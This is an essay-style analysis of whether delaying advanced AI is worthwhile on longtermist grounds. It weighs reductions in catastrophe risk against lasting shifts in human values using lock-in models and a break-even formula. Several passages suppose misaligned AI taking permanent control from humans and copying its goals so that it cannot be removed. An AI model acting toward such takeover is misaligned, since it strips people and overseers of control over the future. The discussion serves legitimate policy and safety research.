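# Delaying AI: Weighing Losses from Value Change Against Reductions in Catastrophic Risk

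## What a delay in AI could gain and lose

Governments and companies can influence when advanced artificial intelligence arrives, and philosophers and policy researchers disagree about whether later would be better. The main reason to delay is safety, because with more time researchers may learn how to keep very capable AI systems under human control. But people alive today would wait longer for any benefits, and by the time AI arrived, different people would hold power, or the same people would hold different values. If AI then made those values hard to replace, a shift for the worse during the delay could last far longer than the delay itself.

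### Delay, catastrophe and lock-in

Delay here means any course of action that makes advanced AI arrive later than it otherwise would. Developers might stop work for a time (a pause), continue more slowly (a slowdown), or put off training or launching a system they could already build (a later start). Proposed delays vary widely in length. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would almost certainly doom humanity, want a treaty with no end date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that under many assumptions the best course for people now alive is to move fast and then pause briefly before full deployment. In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until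 a new federal department has set safety rules, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

An AI catastrophe means either human extinction or an AI takeover, in which humans permanently lose control to misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with the ones people meant it to have). A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, and even if it did, the AI systems might build a civilisation of their own. Some critics therefore deny that a takeover would destroy the future's value the way an asteroid strike might.

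Values matter here because of value lock-in, a state in which the values governing the world become very hard to change for an extremely long time. Past regimes have found this difficult to achieve because rulers die, their heirs disagree with them, and officials quietly stop enforcing rules they no longer believe in. AI systems that held a fixed goal and copied themselves without error might not drift in this way, so a government or company that handed its institutions over to them could in principle preserve its aims long after everyone who chose them had died. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how the date of advanced AI affects what people can do about it, describes two routes to premature lock-in. People might hand control to AI they had aligned to hastily chosen values, or they might use technology to stop themselves or their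 descendants from seriously considering other values.

Nobody knows whether lock-in will happen. If it happens soon after advanced AI arrives, a great deal depends on the prevailing values, meaning the moral and political values of those who hold power when advanced AI arrives, weighted by how much they control. Delaying AI changes who holds power at that point.

### What the lost time costs

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are among the most important moral considerations. Much of the case for it rests on how long the future could be. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) compares about 5,000 years of recorded history with the 200,000 or more years humanity has left if it lasts as long as a typical mammalian species. Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, and stars will keep forming for trillions. Many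 longtermists also think AI is the leading source of existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the arguments for this belief are weak, poverty, global health and climate change become higher priorities.

At first sight, a longtermist should find any delay appalling, for reasons Bostrom (2003) sets out in *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computer operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could sustain 10²⁵ simulated human minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸ at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person, Bostrom's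 lower estimate assumes 10¹⁰ biological humans per star, which still gives more than 10¹³ potential lives lost per second.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. A catastrophe would destroy all of the enormous future value he describes, whereas a realistic delay of years or decades would lose only a small fraction of it, because galaxies last for billions of years. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. His maxim for utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, is "Minimize existential risk!" The argument holds on most views that add up the good in different lives and do not heavily discount the good of later ones, even if they are not strictly utilitarian.

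Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI safety, estimates that a one-year delay would lose about one part in 10 billion of the available cosmic resources. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives a figure twice as large, one part in five billion.

Numbers of this size follow from the expansion of the universe. Because of it, a spacecraft that left today at close to the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Each year of delay reduces that radius by one light year. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion a year, or one part in 5.5 billion.

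A ten-year delay loses one billionth of the future at Greenblatt's rate. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would save ten million times as much, which would justify waiting up to 100 million years. At Ord's rate the limit is 50 million years, but this twofold difference makes no practical difference to the decision.

Even the sign of this tiny loss is uncertain. Ord shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the value of speeding up progress depends on whether doing so also brings forward the end of humanity. Similarly, if humanity's end has a fixed date, a delay leaves fewer good years before it. If the delay postpones the end by an equal amount, humanity has the same history a little later and loses nothing.

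All this looks different on a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who exist now (and, in some versions, those who will exist anyway) count, and it is no loss if other people never exist. Bostrom notes in his 2026 paper that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to about 62 million a year. A successful superintelligence might have cured many of them. He had already granted in 2003 that someone with this view has to balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe, and that balance may not favor caution. The comparison that follows takes the longtermist view, on which a year of waiting loses almost nothing and a lasting change in values can lose a great deal.

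### The two indirect effects

If lost time matters so little to a longtermist, the decision depends on a delay's other effects. A delay may change the risk of catastrophe and the prevailing values.

The usual case for delay rests on the first of these. Forethought expects a lower chance of AI takeover if AI arrives later, because more money and researchers will have gone into preventing it and fields such as cybersecurity and philosophy will have had more time to produce useful work. But delay may not reduce the risk. Today's systems acquire a detailed grasp of human values by learning from human writing, and Forethought concedes that this may make the current approach unusually safe. A more dangerous approach could replace it during a long delay. Bostrom adds that computer hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause on AI. Developers could then use all the accumulated progress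 at once when the pause ends, and AI may advance faster and more dangerously than if it had never stopped. War and pandemics also remain possible during a delay, with no advanced AI to help prevent them.

*Astronomical Waste* barely addresses the second effect. Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, which he calls a weak assumption, and focuses on whether humanity colonises space at all. Yet a civilisation could settle the whole supercluster and still achieve only 70 percent of what it would have under better values. His definition of existential risk covers the extreme cases, since it includes any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of Earth-originating life, but it would not cover a permanent loss of a few percent.

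His arithmetic still applies to value change. Permanently losing 1 percent of the future's value is roughly as bad as adding a percentage point to the risk of extinction, and either one outweighs a ten-year delay by a factor of about ten million. So a longtermist who favours delay because small reductions in risk justify long waits cannot dismiss small changes in values.

### The argument against delay

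Set out in premises, the argument from value change runs as follows.

1. The values of those who hold power will change during the delay.
2. In expectation, the change will be for the worse.
3. The change will persist into the long-run future.
4. The resulting loss is greater than the gain from a lower risk of AI catastrophe.

If all four hold, delay makes the future worse in expectation.

Premise 1 is close to certain for a delay of decades and doubtful for one of a few months. It can hold even if nobody changes their mind, because power can shift from one group to another. In Forethought's example, the leading AI projects are now in the West, but a longer wait for advanced AI improves China's chances of leading and would likely give authoritarian governments control over more of the future.

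That example also supports premise 2, at least for people who think authoritarian rule is worse. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire adds further support, since several involve changes in values or in who holds power. A strong enforcement apparatus could push the future toward totalitarianism. Recession and lowered hopes could convince people that they are fighting over a fixed stock of resources, and so feed conflict and tribalism. A national security exemption could move AI work from civilian to military hands, with less democratic oversight, and a ban that binds only some countries could shift it to less scrupulous developers. Bostrom assigns no probabilities to these possibilities. Most are also effects of a badly designed pause, and are much less relevant to a modest slowdown that doesn't need heavy enforcement.

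There are also reasons to expect improvement. Forethought mentions that philosophy and the design of institutions could progress further, and that governments would have had years to get used to weaker AI. It also expects AI to advance more gradually if it arrives later, which would give institutions more warning of dangers such as a small group seizing control. Premise 2 is about the net effect of the good and bad changes, so a list of bad ones cannot establish it.

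Lock-in matters for premise 3. If advanced AI fixes whatever values prevail when it arrives, a shift in values at that time could last as long as civilisation does. If people go on arguing and revising their views afterwards, the shift may fade within a few generations, as many past shifts have, and affect only a negligible share of the long-run future. Sceptics about longtermism make a more general version of this point, arguing that since experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, nobody should claim to know what an AI policy will do over a billion.

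Scepticism about whether human values at the time of AI's arrival will have a lasting effect poses a problem for both sides. It also raises the question of whether a misaligned AI's values would have one, and much of the case for delay assumes that they would. The exception is extinction with no successor, because nobody would be left to put things right.

Someone can accept the first three premises and still favour delay. Values might get worse and stay worse, but by too little to matter compared with the catastrophe that the extra years helped to avert. Premise 4 is the quantitative claim that the loss is not that small, and the rest of the text tests it.

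### A common unit

Comparing a lower chance of catastrophe with a worse set of values requires measuring both on the same scale. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* offers a way to do this, using a curve that shows how much value humanity realises at each moment from now until its end. The value of the future is the area under the curve, and the value of altering the future is the area between the old curve and the new one. Extinction cuts the curve short, while worse values lower it for as long as they last. Lost time on its own shifts the later part of the curve to the right, and whether this removes any area depends on whether the end moves too.

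On the scale used below, 1 is the total value the future would have under present values if no catastrophe occurred. Extinction that leaves nothing of value behind scores 0. If prevailing values worsen during a delay, so that a future without catastrophe realises only 95 percent of that total, it scores 0.95, a loss of 0.05. If values improve, the score can exceed 1, so the loss that counts is net of improvements. A future with more suffering than good would score below 0. An AI takeover has no obvious place on the scale, because people disagree about how much a world run by misaligned AI would be worth.

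Present values are set at 1 because they are the values that would prevail if advanced AI arrived now. This does not imply that they are good, and someone who thinks poorly of them will expect a delay to lose less value, or even to gain some. The comparison also doesn't require an estimate of how large the future will be, because a percentage point of extinction risk is worth a hundredth of the future's value whether it holds 10²³ people or 10³⁸.

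## What counts as a loss from value change

The expected loss from value change, written λ (lambda), is the share of the future's value, given no catastrophe, that we should expect to lose through value change if we delay, net of any improvements. For example, if value change during a delay lowered the average score of a future without catastrophe from 1 to 0.97, λ would be 3 percent. If λ is negative, we should expect the changes in values to make the future better.

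Some harms from value change don't count toward λ. For example, a delay might bring a more reckless government to power and so make a catastrophe more likely. That harm reduces Δ, the number of percentage points by which the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe. λ includes only the effect that the government's values would have on a future that avoided catastrophe. Changes that would have happened without the delay count toward neither λ nor Δ.

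### Net loss and gross change

In the simplest case, values either get worse by one amount or get better by another. Then

λ = q × [(chance of worsening × share lost) − (chance of improvement × share gained)]

where q is persistence, the fraction of a shift in values that lasts into the long-run future.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that values worsen enough to lose 20 percent of the future's value, and a 40 percent chance that they improve enough to gain 20 percent. Suppose also that half of either shift persists. Then λ = 0.5 × [(0.6 × 0.2) − (0.4 × 0.2)] = 0.02, a net loss of 2 percent. Possible improvements cancel two-thirds of the expected loss, and half of the remainder fades. Treating the full 20 percent shift as a loss would therefore overstate the loss from delay tenfold.

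These figures are illustrative, and λ is very sensitive to them. It falls to zero at even odds. If the odds stay at 60 to 40 but an improvement would gain only 10 percent, λ doubles to 4 percent.

The formula also assumes that good and bad shifts persist equally, which may be false. A government that silences its critics might keep its values in place longer than one that invites argument. If 60 percent of a bad shift persisted and only 40 percent of a good one, even odds of a good or bad shift would still produce a net loss of 2 percent. But people sometimes work hard to protect changes they regard as moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery.

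### Better or worse by which standard

Whether a change in values counts as a loss depends on the standard used to judge it. One possible standard is present values, meaning what those now in power actually want. Another is the values they would endorse after reflection, with more information and time to hear the arguments. A third is an impartial moral view, such as utilitarianism, whether or not anyone in power accepts it.

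The treatment of digital minds shows how widely judgments about what counts as a loss can differ. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) expect digital beings to vastly outnumber biological ones if they become common. If people own digital beings like any other software, most of the minds in existence might have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital beings get full voting rights, they may soon outvote everyone else, which someone who thinks human values are distinctively important could see as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

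During a 20-year delay, those in power might come to believe that digital minds have the same moral claims as people, and plan to share out resources accordingly. The table shows three ways to score this change, using invented numbers.

| Standard | Verdict on the change | λ if half of it persists |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | A 10 percent loss, because people get less of what they now want | 5 percent |
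| Values endorsed after reflection | A 70 percent chance that today's powerholders would come to approve (a 10 percent gain) and a 30 percent chance that they would not (a 10 percent loss) | −2 percent |
| An impartial view that counts all conscious minds equally | A 30 percent gain | −15 percent |

Judging value change by present values makes the argument against delay too easy. Almost any change in what powerful people want will look like a loss to people who now want something else, so the premise that values will get worse becomes almost true by definition. By the same standard, slaveholding societies should have feared abolition. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. Prevailing moral beliefs sustained these practices,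 and often even the victims did not see them as wrong.

They think we are living through a moral catastrophe today too, partly because tens of billions of farmed animals a year lead miserable lives. Many other moral views also condemn the present. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die from easily preventable diseases. So most impartial views imply that the world could be much better, but their adherents disagree about which changes would improve it. A religious conservative who sees the last century as a decline may well expect another few decades to make things worse.

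The reflective standard seems to favour delay, at least if people tend to learn from moral argument. According to Stein's review of *What We Owe to the Future*, MacAskill thinks later generations will probably have greater moral insight than we do, and that we should avoid locking in our values for them.

The economist Robin Hanson is much less inclined to attribute value change to insight. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, that over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, even if nobody builds advanced AI. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls human-level AIs "literally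 our descendants" and regards the urge to fight them as an evolutionary mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training tells us little about what an AI will want once it is powerful. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that this argument proves too much, because it would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts a debate in which Katja Grace says she would accept a change in which foods she likes, but not the loss of the underlying value of enjoying what she eats. By this distinction, some cultural change may be harmless, with λ close to zero, even if it looks dramatic.

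In an essay on Hanson's views, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson may overestimate how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by our values if they could reflect on them. If someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might agree. In that case, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reason has much to do with how values change, and Carlsmith argues that this makes drift more alarming. If future humans would create a world that we would find worthless even on reflection, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to want more influence over it.

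Carlsmith also explains why we can't settle the matter by asking whether future people will be glad of the change. Nearly everyone is glad that the process that produced them did not produce people with other values, and this would be true even of a civilisation devoted to maximising suffering.

Reflective values have a practical advantage over the other two standards. 

If moral truths exist and reflection would reveal them, judging by reflective values gives the same answer as judging by the correct impartial view. If there are no moral truths, the people deciding about a delay still have reason to care about reflective values.

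Any standard for what counts as a loss has to apply to AI takeover as well. Someone who accepts changes in human values because future people are entitled to their own values can't count a misaligned AI's values as a loss merely because they are different.

### How different values become different outcomes

A change of opinion can cause a loss only when someone with power acts on it. If people with worse values control 30 percent of all resources and do half as much good with each unit, the future loses 15 percent of its value, assuming that value adds up across resources.

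Bargaining could make the loss smaller. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that a minority who want to do good might secure highly valuable outcomes by trade. For example, the minority might give up influence on Earth in return for distant galaxies that few others care about. A shift in majority opinion would then matter less than it seems. But threats could cancel or reverse the gains, since a group can also get its way by threatening to create things that others find abhorrent.

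In other cases, a disagreement that is minor today could become enormous. Some philosophers think that only conscious experience makes a life go well, while others also value friendship, knowledge and autonomy. The two views currently support much the same policies, because health, education and money serve all these ends. *No Easy Eutopia* describes how they would support very different choices in a civilisation that could design new minds. Such a civilisation might fill the universe with blissful "happiness machines" without meaningful autonomy, which would be close to ideal on the first view and nearly worthless on the second.

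The loss from such errors depends on whether the right moral view is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call easygoing or fussy. On an easygoing view, a wide range of futures come close in value to the best one, while on a fussy view only a narrow range do. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1, defining the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has a value above 0.5 if it is better than a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

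One test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily, with very little suffering, including among animals. An easygoing liberal would rate it highly. But if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, this society achieves only a tiny fraction of the possible value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible. Even a society that used every galaxy might fall far short, because the best uses of resources may be far better than nearly all the others.

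Putting an upper limit on value does not necessarily make a near-ideal future easier to reach. Suppose that a view counts goods and bads separately, weighs them equally, and treats a single star system of happy people as at least halfway to the limit. Then one star system's worth of suffering among 10²² flourishing ones keeps the future's value below half the limit. Views that subtract bads from goods before applying the limit are more easygoing about which futures count as near-ideal, but they oddly imply that a tiny change in the balance can turn a future as bad as extinction into a near-ideal one. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong.

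They also offer a simple model of why one flaw might do so much damage. In this model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. Raising the lowest score to 0.9 would make the product about 0.64, thirty times as high. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value is about 0.03, and even a future at the 75th percentile reaches only 0.034.

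Fussy views can make λ large, since any slip in values could be ruinous. Suppose that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from a 2 percent chance of hitting a narrow target. A delay that cut this chance to 1.9 percent would lose 5 percent of the future's expected value. On an easygoing view, a loss of that size would require something like a fall from 0.8 to 0.76 in the value of an already good future.

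However, a fussy view also implies that present values would probably not produce a near-best future. λ measures losses relative to the future that present values would produce. If that future is far from the best one, changing values could gain many times its value, but could lose more than 100 percent of it only if the future became worse than extinction. A 1 percent chance of a future ten times as good would add 0.09 in expectation, which offsets three-quarters of the 0.12 expected loss in the earlier example. So *No Easy Eutopia* implies that value change matters more, but it doesn't show that delay makes things worse.

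People who are unsure which view is right can average the views' scores only after choosing how to put them on one scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal credence to three views. Common-sense utopia scores almost nothing on the one unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the two bounded views, so the average is about 0.53. This average treats the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future as the same on all three views. That choice is arbitrary, and other choices can reverse the ranking of options.

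In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions that a future with one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren. Our own world, with all its pain removed, might have about as little value.

### How much of a shift lasts

The case for a high q rests on lock-in. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to preserve a set of values for millions or even trillions of years. They add two reasons why past regimes failed to last, besides the deaths of rulers and the disloyalty of soldiers and officials. One is foreign armies, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. The other is new technology, which favours new values. Agriculture,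 for example, probably favoured hierarchy by crowding people together.

Advanced AI could remove all these causes of change. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems need not age, and an aligned AI army would not mutiny. Once people had invented every major technology, their values would no longer be unsettled by new ones.

An institution could store whole minds that understood its founders' wishes and consult them about new dilemmas. It could keep copying errors from building up by storing many copies, because the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially as their number grows. If the AI systems' goals shifted as they learned, the institution could restart an original version, brief it on the situation and let it decide, or take a majority vote among many versions with different experiences.

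Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that values could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation willing to give up progress could stop changing altogether. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible if no aliens interfere. These are claims about what is possible, and they grant that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they could never revise. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky identifies lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own argument that this could be the most important century in history.

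Timing matters as well as feasibility, because a shift that occurs during a delay has to last until lock-in. Suppose lock-in has a chance k of happening each year, and the shift fades at a yearly rate f until then. The average fraction of the shift left at lock-in, q, is k / (k + f). If the shift fades at 2 percent a year, half of it is gone in 35 years. At that rate, q is 0.83 if the yearly chance of lock-in is 10 percent, 0.33 if it is 1 percent, and 0.05 if it is 0.1 percent.

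Under Hanson's assumptions, the fading could be much faster. If AI speeds up cultural change fiftyfold, ten years of drift at today's pace would then take about ten weeks. A ten-year delay would have a visible lasting effect only if lock-in followed very quickly. Hanson doubts that all influence has to come early, and suggests that there might instead be a long period of reacting to how AIs behave and rewarding some behaviours over others.

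In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney models how long-term effects fade. An action makes a lasting difference only if the world stays in the better state it brings about (persistence) and would have stayed out of that state without the action (complement persistence). A reform can fail the first condition because a later government repeals it, or the second because another government would have introduced it anyway. If events that cancel the difference happen at a rate r per year, the chance that it lasts t years is e^(−rt).

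Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. He assumes, deliberately pessimistically, that work on existential risk would have a 2 in 100 trillion chance of making the difference between survival and catastrophe. If humanity eventually settles space, the work on existential risk does more good as long as r is below about 1.35 in 10,000 per year. If humanity stays on Earth, that threshold drops to about 1.2 in 100 million per year.

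He expects r to be higher for changes in values and institutions than for extinction, because later generations can more easily undo such changes, or make them if we don't. His results allow a rough estimate of the effect on q. Suppose that cancelling events occur once in a million years for extinction but once in 10,000 years for a shift in values. In the model where humanity stays on Earth, the shift keeps 1 percent of the value it would have if cancelling events were equally rare for both. In the model where humanity spreads through space, it keeps about 7 parts in 100 million, because most of the value comes long after the shift has disappeared.

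Either figure would make λ negligible, but nobody knows r. Tarsney finds that even a small probability of a very low r can account for most of the expected value of a long-term effect, and the same applies here. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that lock-in preserves the shift and a 90 percent chance that the shift almost entirely fades should set q at about 0.1. In practice, q will be close to the probability that lock-in happens before the shift fades.

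Even without lock-in, a shift in values can have a lasting effect as values continue to change. Tarsney gives the example of a society whose moral quality follows a random walk, with each step equally likely to go up or down. Moving the society from +2 to +3 raises its expected position at every later time by one step. The effect disappears only if something pulls values back toward where they would have been, or a later event resets them.

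### Washing out and the case for preventing takeover

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, applies the idea of washing out to AI safety. He argues that without lock-in, even a first generation of well-aligned AI will eventually be replaced by successors with other values, and beings who don't share ours will settle the stars. Solving alignment would only postpone this. Its value would then be closer to that of ordinary goods, such as curing ageing for people now alive, and delaying AI would postpone those goods.

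One answer is that powerful AI systems with stable goals could stop the values of humans or other AIs from drifting too far. Barnett thinks change will probably continue wherever there is variation and selection, as it did long before humans existed, and that a global regime strict enough to stop it might be worse than the drift.

If Barnett is right, λ shrinks, but so does much of the benefit of preventing a takeover, because the difference between a misaligned AI's values and ours would also fade over time. The benefit of preventing extinction that leaves no successor would not shrink in this way. Tarsney thinks a replacement civilisation would arise, on Earth or from elsewhere, at a rate of no more than about one in a million per year.

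Suppose a delay would cost 4 percent of the future's value through worse values if the shift lasted forever, and would reduce the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points. One of those points is extinction with no successor, and the other two are takeovers by AI whose civilisation is worthless by our standards. Ignoring small corrections, the delay loses 4 percent and gains 3 if every difference in values persists. If half of every such difference fades, the delay loses 2 and gains 2, because the point from extinction does not fade. If nine-tenths fades, it loses 0.4 and gains 1.2. Fading therefore reduces both the loss and the gain, but it reduces the loss proportionally more, which favours delay, provided that some of the risk is of extinction with no successor.

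This assumes that the effects of an AI takeover would fade as fast as those of a change in human values, but they might fade more slowly. A misaligned AI could copy its goals exactly, and humans who had permanently lost control could not remove it, whereas people who still governed themselves could keep correcting their mistakes.

But preventing a takeover helps only as long as the human future stays better than the AI one would have been. Tarsney suggests that civilisations might drift between good and bad states, in which case preserving one might have almost no expected value. He doubts that the value is so low, because the good and the bad would have to cancel almost exactly. Someone who dismisses λ because human values always change still has to explain why a future under human control would stay good.

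## How large a shift in values would cancel a given reduction in risk

### The break-even formula

Suppose a government can choose once between letting advanced AI arrive on schedule and delaying it by a fixed time. If it does not delay, the chance of an AI catastrophe is p. A future without a catastrophe scores 1. A future with one scores u, the value of a future run by misaligned AI as a fraction of the value expected under present values and human control. The expected value of not delaying is

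(1 − p) + pu

A delay lowers the chance of catastrophe to p − Δ, so the chance of avoiding one rises to 1 − p + Δ. But a future without a catastrophe now scores only 1 − λ, because prevailing values have become worse. The expected value of delaying is

(1 − p + Δ)(1 − λ) + (p − Δ)u

Subtracting the value of not delaying from the value of delaying leaves the net benefit of the delay:

Δ(1 − u) − λ(1 − p + Δ)

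The term Δ(1 − u) is the gain in safety. With probability Δ, the delay turns a future worth u into one worth 1. The term λ(1 − p + Δ) is the loss from value change, multiplied by the chance that humans are still in control and can act on their worse values. The gain and the loss are equal at the break-even shift, λ*:

λ* = Δ(1 − u) / (1 − p + Δ)

Delay is worthwhile if λ is smaller than λ*, and a mistake if it is larger.

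The arithmetic is easiest if a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, so u is 0. If a delay cuts the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent, the future is worth 0.8 without the delay and 0.9 × (1 − λ) with it. The two values are equal when λ is 11.1 percent. The table gives this result and three others.

| Risk without delay (p) | Reduction from delay (Δ) | Break-even shift (λ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 10 points | 11.1 percent |
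| 20 percent | 1 point | 1.2 percent |
| 5 percent | 1 point | 1.0 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 points | 33 percent |

At low levels of risk, the break-even shift is only slightly larger than the reduction in risk. A one-point reduction justifies losing about 1 percent of the future's value, whether the risk starts at 5 percent or 20 percent. At high levels of risk, the starting point matters much more. Cutting the risk from 90 percent to 80 percent would double the chance of a future under human control, so it would be worth doing if value change left that future more than half as good as it would otherwise have been. People who expect catastrophe therefore have little reason to worry about value change if they think a delay would reduce the risk.

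A delay can't remove more risk than there is, so λ* can never exceed p(1 − u), which is small for people who think the risk is low. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and expects a delay to reduce the future's value by 6 percent should oppose the delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe.

Solving the formula for the reduction in risk that would make up for a given loss gives λ(1 − p) / (1 − u − λ). If the risk is 20 percent, u is 0 and the expected loss is 2 percent, as in the earlier example with odds of 60 to 40, a delay has to reduce the risk by at least 1.6 points. A delay that halved the risk would be well worth it, but a reduction of only one point would not be enough.

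### Yearly rates and persistence

A loss of 11.1 percent over a ten-year delay is about 1.2 percent a year, since 0.988^10 is roughly 0.89. For the delay that only lowers the risk from 20 percent to 19 percent, the break-even rate is about 0.12 percent a year.

These are rates of lasting loss, so if much of a shift fades, the initial shift has to be larger to do the same damage. If only a fifth persists, the initial shift needed to cancel a halving of the 20 percent risk rises from 11 percent to 56 percent, or nearly 8 percent a year for ten years. The people in power at the end of the delay would need values that, if they lasted forever, would make the future less than half as good as under present values. If only a tenth persists, the required shift is 111 percent, which is possible only if the new values would make the future worse than extinction.

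Low persistence does much less to preserve the benefit of a less effective delay. If the delay reduces the risk by one percentage point and a fifth of the shift persists, an initial shift of about 6 percent would cancel the benefit. All these figures rest on the assumption that the effects of a catastrophe are permanent. If the harm from an AI takeover would also fade, a smaller shift would cancel the gain from preventing it.

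### A product of two factors

When u is 0, the expected value of the future is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by how good the future is if humanity avoids it. In *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a supplement to Forethought's *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) call these factors Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F) and approximate the value of the future as S × F.

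S is the probability that no event this century more or less guarantees a future of almost no value. F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives both this century and the centuries after it, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future has almost no value if it is within a thousandth of 0 on this scale.

MacAskill and Trammell make several approximations to reduce expected value to this product. They ignore value before 2100, which is tiny by longtermist standards, and treat the small value left after a catastrophe as zero. They also assume that nothing we do now affects the chance of surviving later centuries. That chance multiplies the value of every option equally, so leaving it out does not change which option is best.

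MacAskill and Trammell's main example sets S at 80 percent and F at 10 percent. Raising F by one percentage point then does eight times as much good as raising S by one point. They prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in each factor's shortfall from its maximum. Cutting the shortfall in F by 1 percent does 36 times as much good as cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1 percent. For the values of S and F they consider reasonable, this ratio ranges from 1.9 to 9,801, and they settle on about 100.

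That figure measures the size of the problem, not how easy it is to make progress. They guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on Surviving but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. They conclude that Flourishing deserves at least comparable priority.

The eight-to-one ratio is consistent with the break-even shift in the table. If a delay raised S from 80 to 90 percent, a fall in F from 10 to 8.9 percent would cancel the benefit. On MacAskill and Trammell's scale, that is a loss of only 1.1 points against a gain of 10, but it is 11.1 percent of the original F, as in the table. F is measured against the best feasible future, while λ is measured against the future that present values would produce, and only the proportional change affects the decision.

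The same product is the area of a rectangle whose width is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and whose height is the value of the resulting future. A delay makes the rectangle wider and shorter. At break-even its area stays the same, as when it changes from 0.8 wide and 1 high to 0.9 wide and 0.889 high. Forethought uses this kind of diagram in its research note on AI timing, and adds that if an action changes both factors, the change in value should be multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover after the action. That is why the denominator of λ* is 1 − p + Δ rather than 1 − p.

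Brian Tomasik used a similar product in *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He imagines a utilitarian called Bob who wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Let P be the chance that humans colonise space, and suppose U of the N people competing to shape the future share Bob's goal. If everyone has equal influence, the expected value of the future to Bob is about P × U/N.

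Bob can work on preventing extinction, which raises P by X percent of its current value, or on persuasion, which raises U by Y percent. The first is worth X% × P × U/N and the second Y% × P × U/N. Everything except X and Y cancels, so Bob should choose whichever action produces the larger percentage change.

Tomasik thinks persuasion is usually the better choice for people with rare values. He guesses that an organisation with a budget of many millions of dollars would be lucky to achieve an X of 0.1, but could plausibly achieve a Y of 1, 5 or 10. The advantage disappears once a view is popular. If 50 million of the 500 million people competing to shape the future already want utilitronium, 50,000 converts give a Y of only 0.1.

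For the same reason, people with rare values could, by their own standards, lose a lot from a delay. If the number of people who share Bob's goal fell from 5,000 to about 4,440 during a delay, that alone would cancel the benefit to Bob of halving a 20 percent risk.

This depends on other futures being almost worthless to Bob. Tomasik also considers a case in which 1 in 100,000 people want utilitronium and a future without it is worth one ten-thousandth as much as a future full of it. Ordinary futures then supply most of the expected value because they are so much more likely. Even if every supporter disappeared during the delay, Bob would lose only about 9 percent of the expected value, less than the 11.1 percent break-even shift.

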